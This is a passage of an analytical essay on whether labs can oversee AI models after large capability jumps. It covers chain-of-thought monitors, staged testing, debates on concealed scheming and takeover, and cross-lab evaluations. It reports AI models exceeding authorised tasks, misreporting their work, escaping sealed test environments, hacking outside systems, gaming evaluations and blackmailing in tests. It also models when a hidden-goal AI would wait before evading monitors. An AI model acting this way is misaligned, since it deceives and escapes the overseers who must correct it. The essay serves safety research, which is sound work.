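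OpenAI also ran tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and the model sometimes succeeded. The company found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a harmful plan that needs a lot of reasoning would still leave traces for a monitor to find.

In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a measure of how well models can deliberately control what they write in their chains of thought. gentic.news' *OpenAI's New Safety Metric Reveals AI Models Struggle* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking were bad at this, which OpenAI considered encouraging for safety. Forkast gives scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. A safety team relying on the March result would have had about six months before it stopped being true.

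Capability may not be the only reason the reasoning is less readable. Forkast links the change to a design called recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its thinking without writing anything. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people couldn't read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

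OpenAI has evidence that Astra's behaviour improved at the same time. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding tool, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result is hard to interpret if the monitor relied on written reasoning. Suppose each model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 cases from Sol but only 40 from Astra. Astra would receive half as many flags even though it behaved no better. OpenAI's separate alignment tests also found Astra better at respecting security limits, so some of the improvement is probably real. To find out how much, OpenAI would need to know what share of misbehaviour its monitors catch in each model.

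OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. A lab that makes a large jump is in a worse position, because it may not discover that its monitors have stopped working until after it has built the model they were meant to check.

### What OpenAI's tests caught in GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that existing tools can still check a stronger model. OpenAI cancelled its planned October 2026 release after internal testing. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks people authorized and didn't always disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

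The older model was useful here as a baseline. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI only needed to give both models the same tests and compare the results, so the older model didn't have to understand the newer one.

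Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the problem. OpenAI wanted its models to stop giving up when a task became difficult, but a more persistent model may also be more willing to push past a limit. This kind of fault is fairly easy to anticipate, so a lab can write a test for it in advance.

The case is weaker evidence about large jumps. GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to a model OpenAI had released only weeks earlier, so its abilities were probably close to the level the tests were designed for. A lab that has jumped from far behind might not have an older model that it can usefully compare with the new one. If its old model couldn't work on a project for more than an hour, the lab can't compare how the two models behave on the second day. We also can't tell from the cancelled release how many faults the tests missed, since we hear only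 about the ones OpenAI found.

A lab's checks can find a fault without fixing it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1. Infobae reports that this version also omits obstacles more often than before when it describes its work, and that OpenAI is still investigating why.

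That same September, on the 20th, an OpenAI agent still in training got past restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it. The monitor worked, but a more capable model could do a lot of damage in the time people took to respond.

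### Testing in stages

A lab can divide a large capability gap into smaller ones by saving copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and fully testing each one before training continues. It can then repair its monitors while the gap is still small, and use the last checkpoint it trusts to help check the next.

Developers' current rules require some checks before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

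In August, after internal tests of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said in an account of the new security measures that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first. After further tests, OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

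Acting on "we cannot rule it out" is sensible when a test no longer has tasks that are hard for the model. A lab that requires evidence of safety has to stop and build a better test, instead of waiting for proof of danger that the saturated test can't provide.

OpenAI has also added checks on internal use. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, it had an alignment evaluation that could block a model from being used inside the company. Before letting GPT-6.2 Astra do more internal coding, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its own research systems more thoroughly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the High level for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems.

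Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra was commenting on a report in which METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the pace, a lab has half as long to test and repair its tools between steps of the same size.

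A lab can cross a capability threshold after ten small gains or one enormous one, so a threshold doesn't by itself keep the gains small. The lab's safety team will have had far more practice after the ten small gains.

Small steps don't guarantee good supervision either. Burns and colleagues tested a version of staging in which a weak model trained a slightly stronger one, which trained a stronger one, and so on up to the largest model. In chess this worked clearly better than a single large step. In early experiments, it brought only small improvements on the language questions and none on reward modelling, where supervision had worked poorly even across small gaps between models.

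Engels and colleagues' mathematics helps explain when a chain of overseers is worthwhile. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both guarding and escaping. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so we multiply the chances of success at each step. Whether the chain is worthwhile depends on whether Guards have an advantage over Houdinis of the same general ability.

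| Number of steps | Guards have a 400-point advantage | Guards have no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With four steps, each Houdini is 200 points more capable than its Guard. If Guards have a 400-point advantage, the Guard is a net 200 points ahead, so it wins each step about 76% of the time and all four about 33% of the time. Dividing the gap further makes each step safer but adds chances to fail. If Guards have no advantage, they are more likely to lose than win at every step, and extra steps lower the chance of winning them all.

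The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats any failure as final. A lab that notices a failure at one checkpoint can go back to the previous one and try again. It can't do this if the Guard approves a deceptive model that then helps judge its successors.

Checking a model in stages also doesn't give the lab harder tests. If the lab's hardest task takes a person 16 hours and the finished model can do much longer ones, the later checkpoints will all get similar scores near the top. Changing the model's design can make the old monitors inadequate by the first checkpoint, however small the later steps are.

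The lab's staff also need time to learn from each stage. A leading lab usually has months of experience with its previous model, including reports from millions of users, while a checkpoint that exists for a few days provides almost none. A lab that is catching up can get some of that experience only by slowing down. If Meta had split its 21.5-point rise between public models into 2-point steps, it would have needed eleven rounds of testing. At two weeks a round, that would take about five months, during which the frontier would rise another 6 points. The leader, taking its usual step of 2 to 4 points, would need only one or two rounds.

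## Would small steps inside the lab be enough?

Removing the jumps would make a lab safer, but perhaps not safe enough. Even people who expect AI to improve gradually disagree about this. Some think a lab that moves in small steps will see its mistakes early and correct them. Others think an AI could behave well at every step until it is strong enough to defeat its developers, and then turn on them without warning.

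### An AI that waits

Yudkowsky argued for the pessimistic view in September 2021, in the commentary published with Yudkowsky and Christiano's conversation about takeoff speeds. His argument from concealment has five steps:

1. An AI has a goal that its developers would stop it from pursuing if they knew about it.
2. The AI's ability to hide what it is doing improves gradually. Before any AI can hide everything, there will be one that can hide 95%, though perhaps only two hours earlier.
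3. An AI that can hide only 95% expects its developers to catch it, so it does nothing suspicious and waits.
4. An AI that is very sure it can hide everything has no reason to wait, so it acts.
5. The AI's behaviour therefore changes abruptly, although its ability has risen by only a small step.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an AI values reaching its goal at 100 and getting caught at 0. Waiting is worth W, because a better opportunity may come later. If the AI thinks an attempt would succeed with probability p, it acts when:

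100 × p > W

If W is 96, an AI waits at a 95% chance of success and acts at 97%. Few capability tests could detect a difference of two points. But if W is only 20, perhaps because the AI expects its developers to replace it soon, it will act with a 21% chance of success and probably fail.

Yudkowsky accepts that some weaker AI will partly understand its situation and avoid a few things its developers would object to. He expects most developers to welcome this as good behaviour. If they did recognize the danger, he thinks they would try to align the AI and fail, and somebody else would go ahead anyway. In a comment a few days later, he described a slow disaster as a period in which an AI fully conceals its hostile actions. Such a disaster would give people more time but little more information.

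In an argument about AI that improves itself, he also gave an example from nuclear physics of how a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but if it produces 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in ten thousand generations.

The physics shows that such thresholds exist, but not whether deception has one. The argument from concealment depends heavily on its first step, that the AI has a hidden goal, because without one it has no reason to wait. The AI must also judge its own abilities correctly. If it thinks it can hide everything but hides only 90%, it will act too early and give its developers the warning that Yudkowsky thinks they won't get.

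### One chance or many?

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into Before, when no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and After, when an AI that tried to would succeed. Developers have to align the AI Before, using methods that must still work After.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, rejected this division when he posted his impressions of the book. He expects AI to gain different skills at different times, with no single moment when it becomes superhuman. That would give people more than one chance to get alignment right, because they would see accidents and harmful uses long before an AI could kill everyone. They would also have better AI to help with defence and safety research.

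Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Before and After differ in whether people survive their failures and can learn from them. He wrote that moving smoothly between the two "does not change the need to generalize across them". A lab could take a thousand small steps and still have to rely on methods it had tested only on AIs that couldn't win.

Another commenter accepted that the two situations differ but questioned whether the difference matters. The commenter argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too, and that Yudkowsky's argument is too abstract to show that alignment methods are less likely to work in a new situation. The objection is fair, but Yudkowsky can answer that a deceptive AI, unlike an ordinary machine, might notice that it can now win and change its behavior.

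The book's website illustrates this with a co-worker called Bob, whom you are considering making dictator of your country. You could first make him pretend dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there would prove little. Barak answered that there would be many generations of Bobs. They would start as interns, then manage teams, then run a real town and a province, with real opportunities to do harm at every stage. For the book's scenario to happen, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while they were still imperfect at everything else. Barak thinks this is possible but very unlikely.

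He also doubts that a model would pass up every chance to pursue its own goals so that a later model could take over the world. If AIs tended to act covertly, he expects that many copies, from several companies, would reveal it. He and his colleagues had already observed some covert behaviour in experiments.

One reply identified the disagreement as whether people will be able to make methods carry over to AIs that could win. Barak seemed to accept that the methods must carry over, and to argue that people will be able to achieve this. The commenter doubted it because current methods make failures rarer without limiting how bad a failure can be. For example, suppose a lab reduces serious misbehaviour from one task in a hundred to one in a thousand. That is still far too often if its next model is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

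Barak thinks humanity could have many chances and still waste them all, by explaining the failures away or not fixing them in time.

The events of 2026 give his view some support. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before release, and its monitors noticed when an agent got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline. These models didn't hide their misbehaviour perfectly until they could win. But a model that hid its misbehaviour that well would produce no incidents before then, so visible failures in other models don't rule one out.

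### Learning from AIs that get caught

Barak's case depends on what a lab can learn from the models it catches. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed that labs will probably be able to study scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals from its developers. But Greenblatt described a situation in which scheming would be hard to study.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AIs above a capability of 60 can reliably hide their scheming, and that they need 100 to take over. The lab can catch and study schemers up to 60, but its methods have to work at 100. Schemers that can't hide may also differ in important ways from those that can. And if a schemer just below 60 stops misbehaving after the lab retrains it, the lab can't tell whether it has removed the bad goal or taught the model to hide it better.

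Small steps help with part of this problem. A lab that moves two points at a time could study several schemers between 50 and 60, while a lab that jumps from 40 to 100 would study none. But neither lab would get direct evidence about schemers between 60 and 100. Greenblatt suggested deliberately training schemers whose goals conflict with those of other AIs, because they might take more risks or accept a deal to reveal themselves. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest problems to study, but expected useful results, even if they showed that the problem was getting worse.

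If a lab's alignment methods were failing, Barak expects it would see more and worse incidents. One of his co-authors on a study of scheming instead expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero, because models will get better at recognizing tests and companies will train them directly against any misbehaviour they notice. A lab could easily mistake this fall for progress. OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized tests more often than its predecessor makes this worry more serious. Companies may also tolerate more misbehaviour from models that do more valuable work.

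Kokotajlo, who wrote a detailed scenario of AI development called AI 2027, agreed that progress would be fairly continuous, but he expected it to be so fast that no AI would take over its company's data centre and get caught before another AI succeeded. He asked which failures Barak expected to see that would be similar enough to the final one to teach people how to prevent it. Barak replied that each company would release models so often that no model would differ dramatically from the one before, and that each should be better aligned than the last if safety researchers did their job. Kokotajlo doubted that anybody could confirm the improvement, because tests would catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others.

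Barak also asked what evidence would change the pessimists' minds. One commenter wanted to see either near-zero rates of safety failures on tasks that models can already do properly, or a complete understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. He admitted that success would probably not change his overall view, though he would think better of current plans. Barak's co-author warned against the first standard, because a lab that tries to drive a failure rate to zero may only teach its models to hide their failures.

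### Where is the break, if not in capability?

Other readers of the book were also unsure why gradual progress wouldn't help. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects several of their objections and asks what besides FOOM could cause such a sudden change. FOOM is a nickname for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that it soon far surpasses humans.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the critics quoted there, thinks people should stop asking whether humans can align a superintelligence unaided. He imagines humans first aligning an AI slightly below their own level, which then helps them align the next, and so on. He cites Christiano, who agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often confuses these two claims.

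A defender of the book answered that the break comes from undetected scheming. A company may think its alignment training has worked when its models have been scheming for some time. The first model able to take over then does so, and the company finds out only afterward that its earlier tests missed the problem. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to another critical review, likewise holds that the book's core argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

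The person who started the discussion objected that scheming is "an assumption, not a fact", and that predicting near-certain disaster requires a chain of such assumptions. If five independent assumptions are each 90% likely, all five are true only 59% of the time. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, we would need to be about 99% sure of each. The objection would be weaker if the assumptions tended to be true together.

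Another participant compared the problem to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart because rubber seals had become too cold to hold back hot gas. Engineers can improve a seal gradually, but during a launch it either holds or fails. The first speaker replied that this shows a sudden failure is possible, but the book's argument works only if one is almost certain.

This reply weakens the book's prediction more than its warning. A lab that rejects a forecast of 99% should still worry about a 10% chance of hidden scheming. Not all the critics think a smooth trend is enough to keep people safe. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill denied having claimed that things would be fine as long as capability trends continued.

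### What could people do with a year?

Three years before these arguments, Rohin Shah discussed a more specific version of the question with Connor Leahy, who led the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy put the chance that AI gets out of control and disempowers humanity at 90%. Shah put it below 50%.

Leahy doesn't think a sharp left turn requires deception. He expects AI to gain several abilities that appear only above a certain level of intelligence, such as examining and improving its own thinking. Each could lead to rapid progress. As an AI becomes more capable, it also gains options that its developers never tested. For example, a system trained to make people happy might seem safe until it was able to put everybody on an extremely powerful drug.

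Shah proposed that people are keeping up with an AI if they can judge with high confidence, perhaps after a lot of work, whether any single decision it makes is good. Once they can't, they have to trust the AI, so its goals at that moment matter a great deal. Shah thought people might keep up until AIs pursued goals about as consistently as humans do. He would then be roughly as hopeful about such an AI as he would be about a careful human who became more intelligent. Leahy thought people would lose control before that point, and wasn't confident that even a human would stay safe after becoming more intelligent.

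They came closest to a testable disagreement when Leahy imagined a slight update that accidentally gave a model very different preferences. Shah found it implausible that the updated model would also take over the world. He expected at least a year between AIs that pursue goals as consistently as humans and an AI that could take over. Leahy thought the gap could be shorter, but accepted a year for the sake of argument and asked what people would do with that time.

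Shah said developers would already have better tools for supervising AI and teams trained to use them. These teams would notice the model becoming more consistent in its goals, put extra effort into training it, and correct it whenever it did something they didn't want. They would also use interpretability tools to find situations in which it would misbehave. He admitted that the model might still learn to deceive them, but thought good goals might be easier for it to learn. Leahy answered that this assumed the tools would exist when people needed them, and that researchers couldn't even find or fix all the failures of current language models.

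Shah's year would start when some lab first built an AI with such consistent goals. If a rival jumped to the same level nine months later, it would have only three months left to do the work he described.

### What a jump adds

On Barak's view, a sudden jump inside one lab is most of the problem. He expects each company's models to differ only a little from one to the next, and he expects people to learn from the series. A lab that makes a large jump skips many of these steps, so its first serious failure may come in a model that can do great harm. Without the jump, the main remaining danger is that people see the failures and don't fix them.

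Yudkowsky thinks the jump worsens a problem that would exist even without it. The jump removes the AIs that scheme clumsily and might have given the lab a warning, but he doesn't expect that warning to help much.

How much danger a jump adds depends on how long an AI is willing to wait before trying to take over. One commenter on Barak's post imagined an AI whose chance of succeeding rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts once that chance reaches 23%. Its first attempt would have a 77% chance of failing. If the lab instead jumped straight to a model with a 99% chance, the first attempt would be about four times as likely to succeed. But if the AI waits until its chance is 96%, small steps lower the first attempt's chance of success only from 99% to 96%.

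The same commenter suggested tricking the AI into thinking its chances were five percentage points higher than they were. It would then act on day 18, with a real chance of 18%. He wasn't sure what the lab should do after stopping it. If the lab learned nothing from failed attempts, and three successive models tried with chances of 23%, 24% and 25%, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 56%.

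## Do competitors make one lab's jump less dangerous?

Competitors can make a jump less dangerous if the lab is catching up, because other labs already have models about as strong as its new one. Those labs could share their tests or describe faults they found in their own models, and their models could help defend everyone else if the new one went wrong. A leading lab gets much less of this help, since nobody else has a model as strong as its own. Competition also leaves every lab less time to check its models.

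### Borrowing a rival's tests

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a simple form of this help. Each ran some of its own alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their results in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with two Claude models included for comparison. In the largest test, a version of Claude invented difficult situations and played the users in long conversations, which Claude then scored. The researchers found no model "egregiously misaligned", but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as developing spyware or planning an attack on a sporting event. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning it agreed with users or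 praised them too readily.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests for scheming, Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

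Both labs worked through the public interface available to any paying software developer, and each relaxed some of its safety filters so the other could finish its tests. Bowman and colleagues couldn't run the tests that need a model's private reasoning, and reading that reasoning is one of the best ways for a weaker monitor to check a stronger model. The models had also been public for some time, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out.

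The exercise showed that a test built for one lab's models may not work properly on another's. Anthropic's software was designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6% of conversations. The SHADE-Arena test requires a model to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but the researchers attributed most of the difference to their own software, which didn't preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Another lab that ran the test this way could badly underestimate how good its new model is at sabotage.

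Borrowed tests may also miss faults that only the new model has. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude models prompts that people had found by searching for ways to make OpenAI's own models break their instructions. The Claude models did well, as OpenAI expected, because the prompts targeted other models' weaknesses. Finding Claude's weaknesses would have required the same kind of search on Claude.

Both companies still found the exercise useful. OpenAI was already working on most of the problems Anthropic found, but some of the tests covered behaviour it hadn't prioritised, such as models reporting apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. But Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with another lab's models. They think publishing the tests is easier, as Anthropic has done with SHADE-Arena.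 A lab that is catching up can then use them without asking a competitor for permission.

### Borrowing a rival's model

A trailing lab could gain even more by using the leader's model as an overseer. In the earlier example, the lab's new model is 8.5 points stronger than its old one but only 1 point stronger than the leader's. Meta's previous flagship scored 21.5 points less than its new model, Muse Spark, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which was already public, scored 3.3 points more than Muse Spark. With GPT-5.4 Pro as an overseer, Meta could in principle have had no oversight gap on this scale.

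A small gap wouldn't guarantee good oversight, as the reward modelling experiments showed. The lab would also have to let a competitor's model read the new model's work, which might include unreleased code and research plans. A lab seems unlikely to do this for its most secret projects unless it could run the overseer on its own computers.

The leader also has reasons to refuse. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described plans for a second round of testing. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reports that each company would have tested the other's commercial models and agreed not to keep the data. It isn't clear whether the talks were still going on. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes them as continuing, but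 Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a second-hand account that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons".

Ehsan, who writes for investors, doubts that voluntary testing between rivals can last, and suggests some possible reasons. A tester learns where a rival's model is strong and where it fails, which companies normally treat as a trade secret. The tester could also train a cheaper model on the answers it collects (distillation). And if a company released a model after a competitor had warned it in writing about a fault, the warning could be used against it in court. The company that opens its model to testing bears all of these risks, while much of the benefit goes to the public.

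A lab that wants to catch up through distillation has the most to learn from the leader's model, so the leader has the most reason to keep it out. Companies already enforce such limits. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI violated Anthropic's terms of service, although the 2025 exercise still went ahead.

Labs also worry that people will carry their secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about outside evaluators who would work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. One proposal would bar evaluators from working at two labs at once. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to bring a useful monitoring method from one lab to the other.

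Some labs may be cooperating out of public view. OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said this had been going on for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). The work could involve anything from regular meetings to shared monitors.

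StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze* (2026) reports that Musk proposed going much further, by having the leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. His plan would fix one weakness of the 2025 exercise, in which the labs tested only models already public. But it would require companies to show their newest models to the competitors from whom they most want to keep them.

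### Warnings from other labs

A lab can learn from a competitor's accident without borrowing anything, if it hears about the accident in time and its own models have a similar fault.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes similar accidents at the two companies in 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Claude models reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed and broke into other organizations' real systems. Either company could have used a warning from the other to check whether its own test environments were sealed.

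Anthropic's incidents went back to April, but it disclosed them on 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and too late to help OpenAI. If Anthropic had discovered and reported the first one in April, OpenAI would have had more than two months to check its test environments. Anthropic may not have known about its incidents at the time, in which case even a rule requiring immediate disclosure wouldn't have helped.

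Other faults vary a lot from lab to lab. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured how often models exploit gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had little reason to expect Gemini's rate to be so high.

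These rates are uncertain because Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, and GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at recognizing tests, which might have lowered its score. Still, a gap between under 1% and over 60% is too wide to ignore. A competitor's good record is weak evidence about another lab's model, even if the two models are equally capable.

Warnings are also more useful to a lab that is behind. If a fault appears only in models that score above 160, the leader will usually encounter it first, without a warning. If the leader has described the fault, a lab that later jumps from 150 to 161 can look for it from the first day.

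A warning also has to persuade people. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, Christiano imagined an experiment in which an AI behaves well as long as an overseer can correct it, then disables the overseer as soon as it is clever enough, without any failed attempts in between. He thought evidence like this would convince the leading labs. Alfour doubted experiments would be compelling enough and, like Yudkowsky, expected a dangerous AI to wait until it thought it could succeed.

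### Can rival models keep each other in check?

Even if the labs share nothing, each lab's model might limit what the others can do. Christiano's 2018 essay supports this idea, because he expected a slightly worse AI to come first and bring almost as much military power. He argued that if a project could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it, and made huge profits in the meantime. So by the time the strongest AI arrived, other people would already have systems that could do practically the same things.

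Yudkowsky answered that a system's predecessors can share most of its technology but have little of its impact. As one example, he said nobody launched a digital currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and got 10% as many transactions.

This objection is much weaker when a lab is only catching up. If the lab passes the leader by 1 point, the leader's model is almost as strong and may have been in use for months. Meta's Muse Spark didn't reach the record, so stronger models were already available to defend against it. Christiano's argument is weaker when a leader jumps well ahead, because the best rival model may be several points behind.

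But Yudkowsky pointed out in the same debate that competitors also have to be able to trust their own models. Suppose the leader's best model scores 160, but the best model it trusts to defend its computers unsupervised scores 150. If a rival's model that scores 161 then gets out of control, the leader's trusted defender is 11 points weaker. Comparing only the strongest models would show a gap of 1 point.

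The rival models may also have the same fault. Suppose three labs have equally strong models, and each model has a 10% chance of secretly working against its developer. If the causes are independent, all three models have the fault only once in a thousand cases. But labs use similar training methods, and a weakness in a method they share could affect every model at once. If s is the chance of a shared cause and p is each model's chance of having the fault for some other reason, then:

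P(all n models have the fault) = s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

The next table keeps each model's total risk at 10% and changes only how much of it comes from a shared cause.

| Risk from a shared cause | All 3 models have the fault | All 10 models have the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half | 5% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If the labs' risks are independent, adding competitors makes it very likely that at least one lab has a sound model. But if even half the risk is shared, going from three labs to ten makes almost no difference. Two models that are both deceiving their developers can't be relied on to protect people from each other.

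Nobody knows how much of the risk is shared. Bowman and colleagues tested models from both labs in invented situations where a model could blackmail someone or leak confidential documents. They concluded that every model would do something harmful like this given the right prompt, though at different rates. Gray Swan's results show very large differences in cheating. Both findings concern faults researchers could see, but a deceptive model would try to hide the kind of fault that matters most here.

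Competition between labs can provide both warnings and protection, but these two benefits conflict. The more labs copy each other's methods, the more likely their models are to have the same faults. That makes one lab's accident a more useful warning to the others, but it also makes a rival's model a weaker defence, because it is more likely to fail in the same way.

### Who has time to check?

Competition also discourages labs from checking their models, because a lab that stops to test may fall behind. Alfour told Christiano that AI developers were in a race to the bottom. He expected only 1% to 5% of AI investment to go to alignment, while Christiano expected 5% to 50%. Alfour worried more that money and time would be hard to turn into useful research.

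Christiano and Alfour agreed more closely about delays. Christiano guessed that concern about AI would slow development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. Alfour said much of this delay depended on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which were both worried about the risks and at the forefront. If a less cautious lab takes the lead, the cautious ones can no longer delay the frontier by slowing down.

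The next table shows how far the frontier would rise during each delay at 15 points a year, so we can compare the delays with labs' actual leads.

| Delay | Rise in frontier |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.7 points |
| 3 to 6 months | 3.8 to 7.5 points |
| 1 to 2 years | 15 to 30 points |

OpenAI's two leads in spring 2026 were worth about two and four months of progress. With either one, OpenAI could have spent six extra weeks on testing and stayed ahead, but both were far too small for a year's delay. A lab that wanted to wait a year and stay ahead would need its competitors to wait too.

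In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for this condition is that a careful lab gains little by stopping alone. If its rivals are about to build the same thing, the dangerous model arrives anyway, and the careful lab has less influence over what happens next. But if all the leading labs adopted this condition, none would have to pause when they were level, even if each had found a serious fault. Competition is also usually close, with the median lead lasting about seven weeks.

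Labs have sometimes slowed down despite competition. In late November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). The Chinese news report's title, "I really hope Google crushes them", quotes a user's reply to the announcement. Earlier that month, Anthropic's best public model had been slightly ahead of OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis's index. That fits the idea that a lead makes it easier to wait, though we don't know whether Anthropic would have delayed training if it had been behind.

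Public support for slowing down doesn't always lead to a delay, but a company can delay its most powerful model while still launching other products. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed an essay calling for slower progress, and several of their companies launched new products in early October, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out. These included Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, and new ways to use existing models. Launches like these are poor evidence that a company has broken its word.

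The lab with the weakest tools may also have the least time to improve them. A lab that has just jumped from far behind to 1 point ahead leads by only about 24 days. The established leader is better able to wait, but a rival's jump can suddenly erase its lead. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead and plans to spend four months testing its next model. If a competitor then catches up overnight, the leader no longer has a lead to cover the time it needs for testing.

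## What can outside evaluators add?

A lab that suddenly catches up needs tests that have already been used on models as strong as its new one. Its competitors have such tests but have reasons to keep them private. An outside evaluator that works with several labs can offer similar experience, and it doesn't sell a rival model. It can do less for the leading lab, because no outsider has tested anything stronger than that lab's own models. It also can't help much with any lab's model if it gets access too late.

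### Experience from other labs' models

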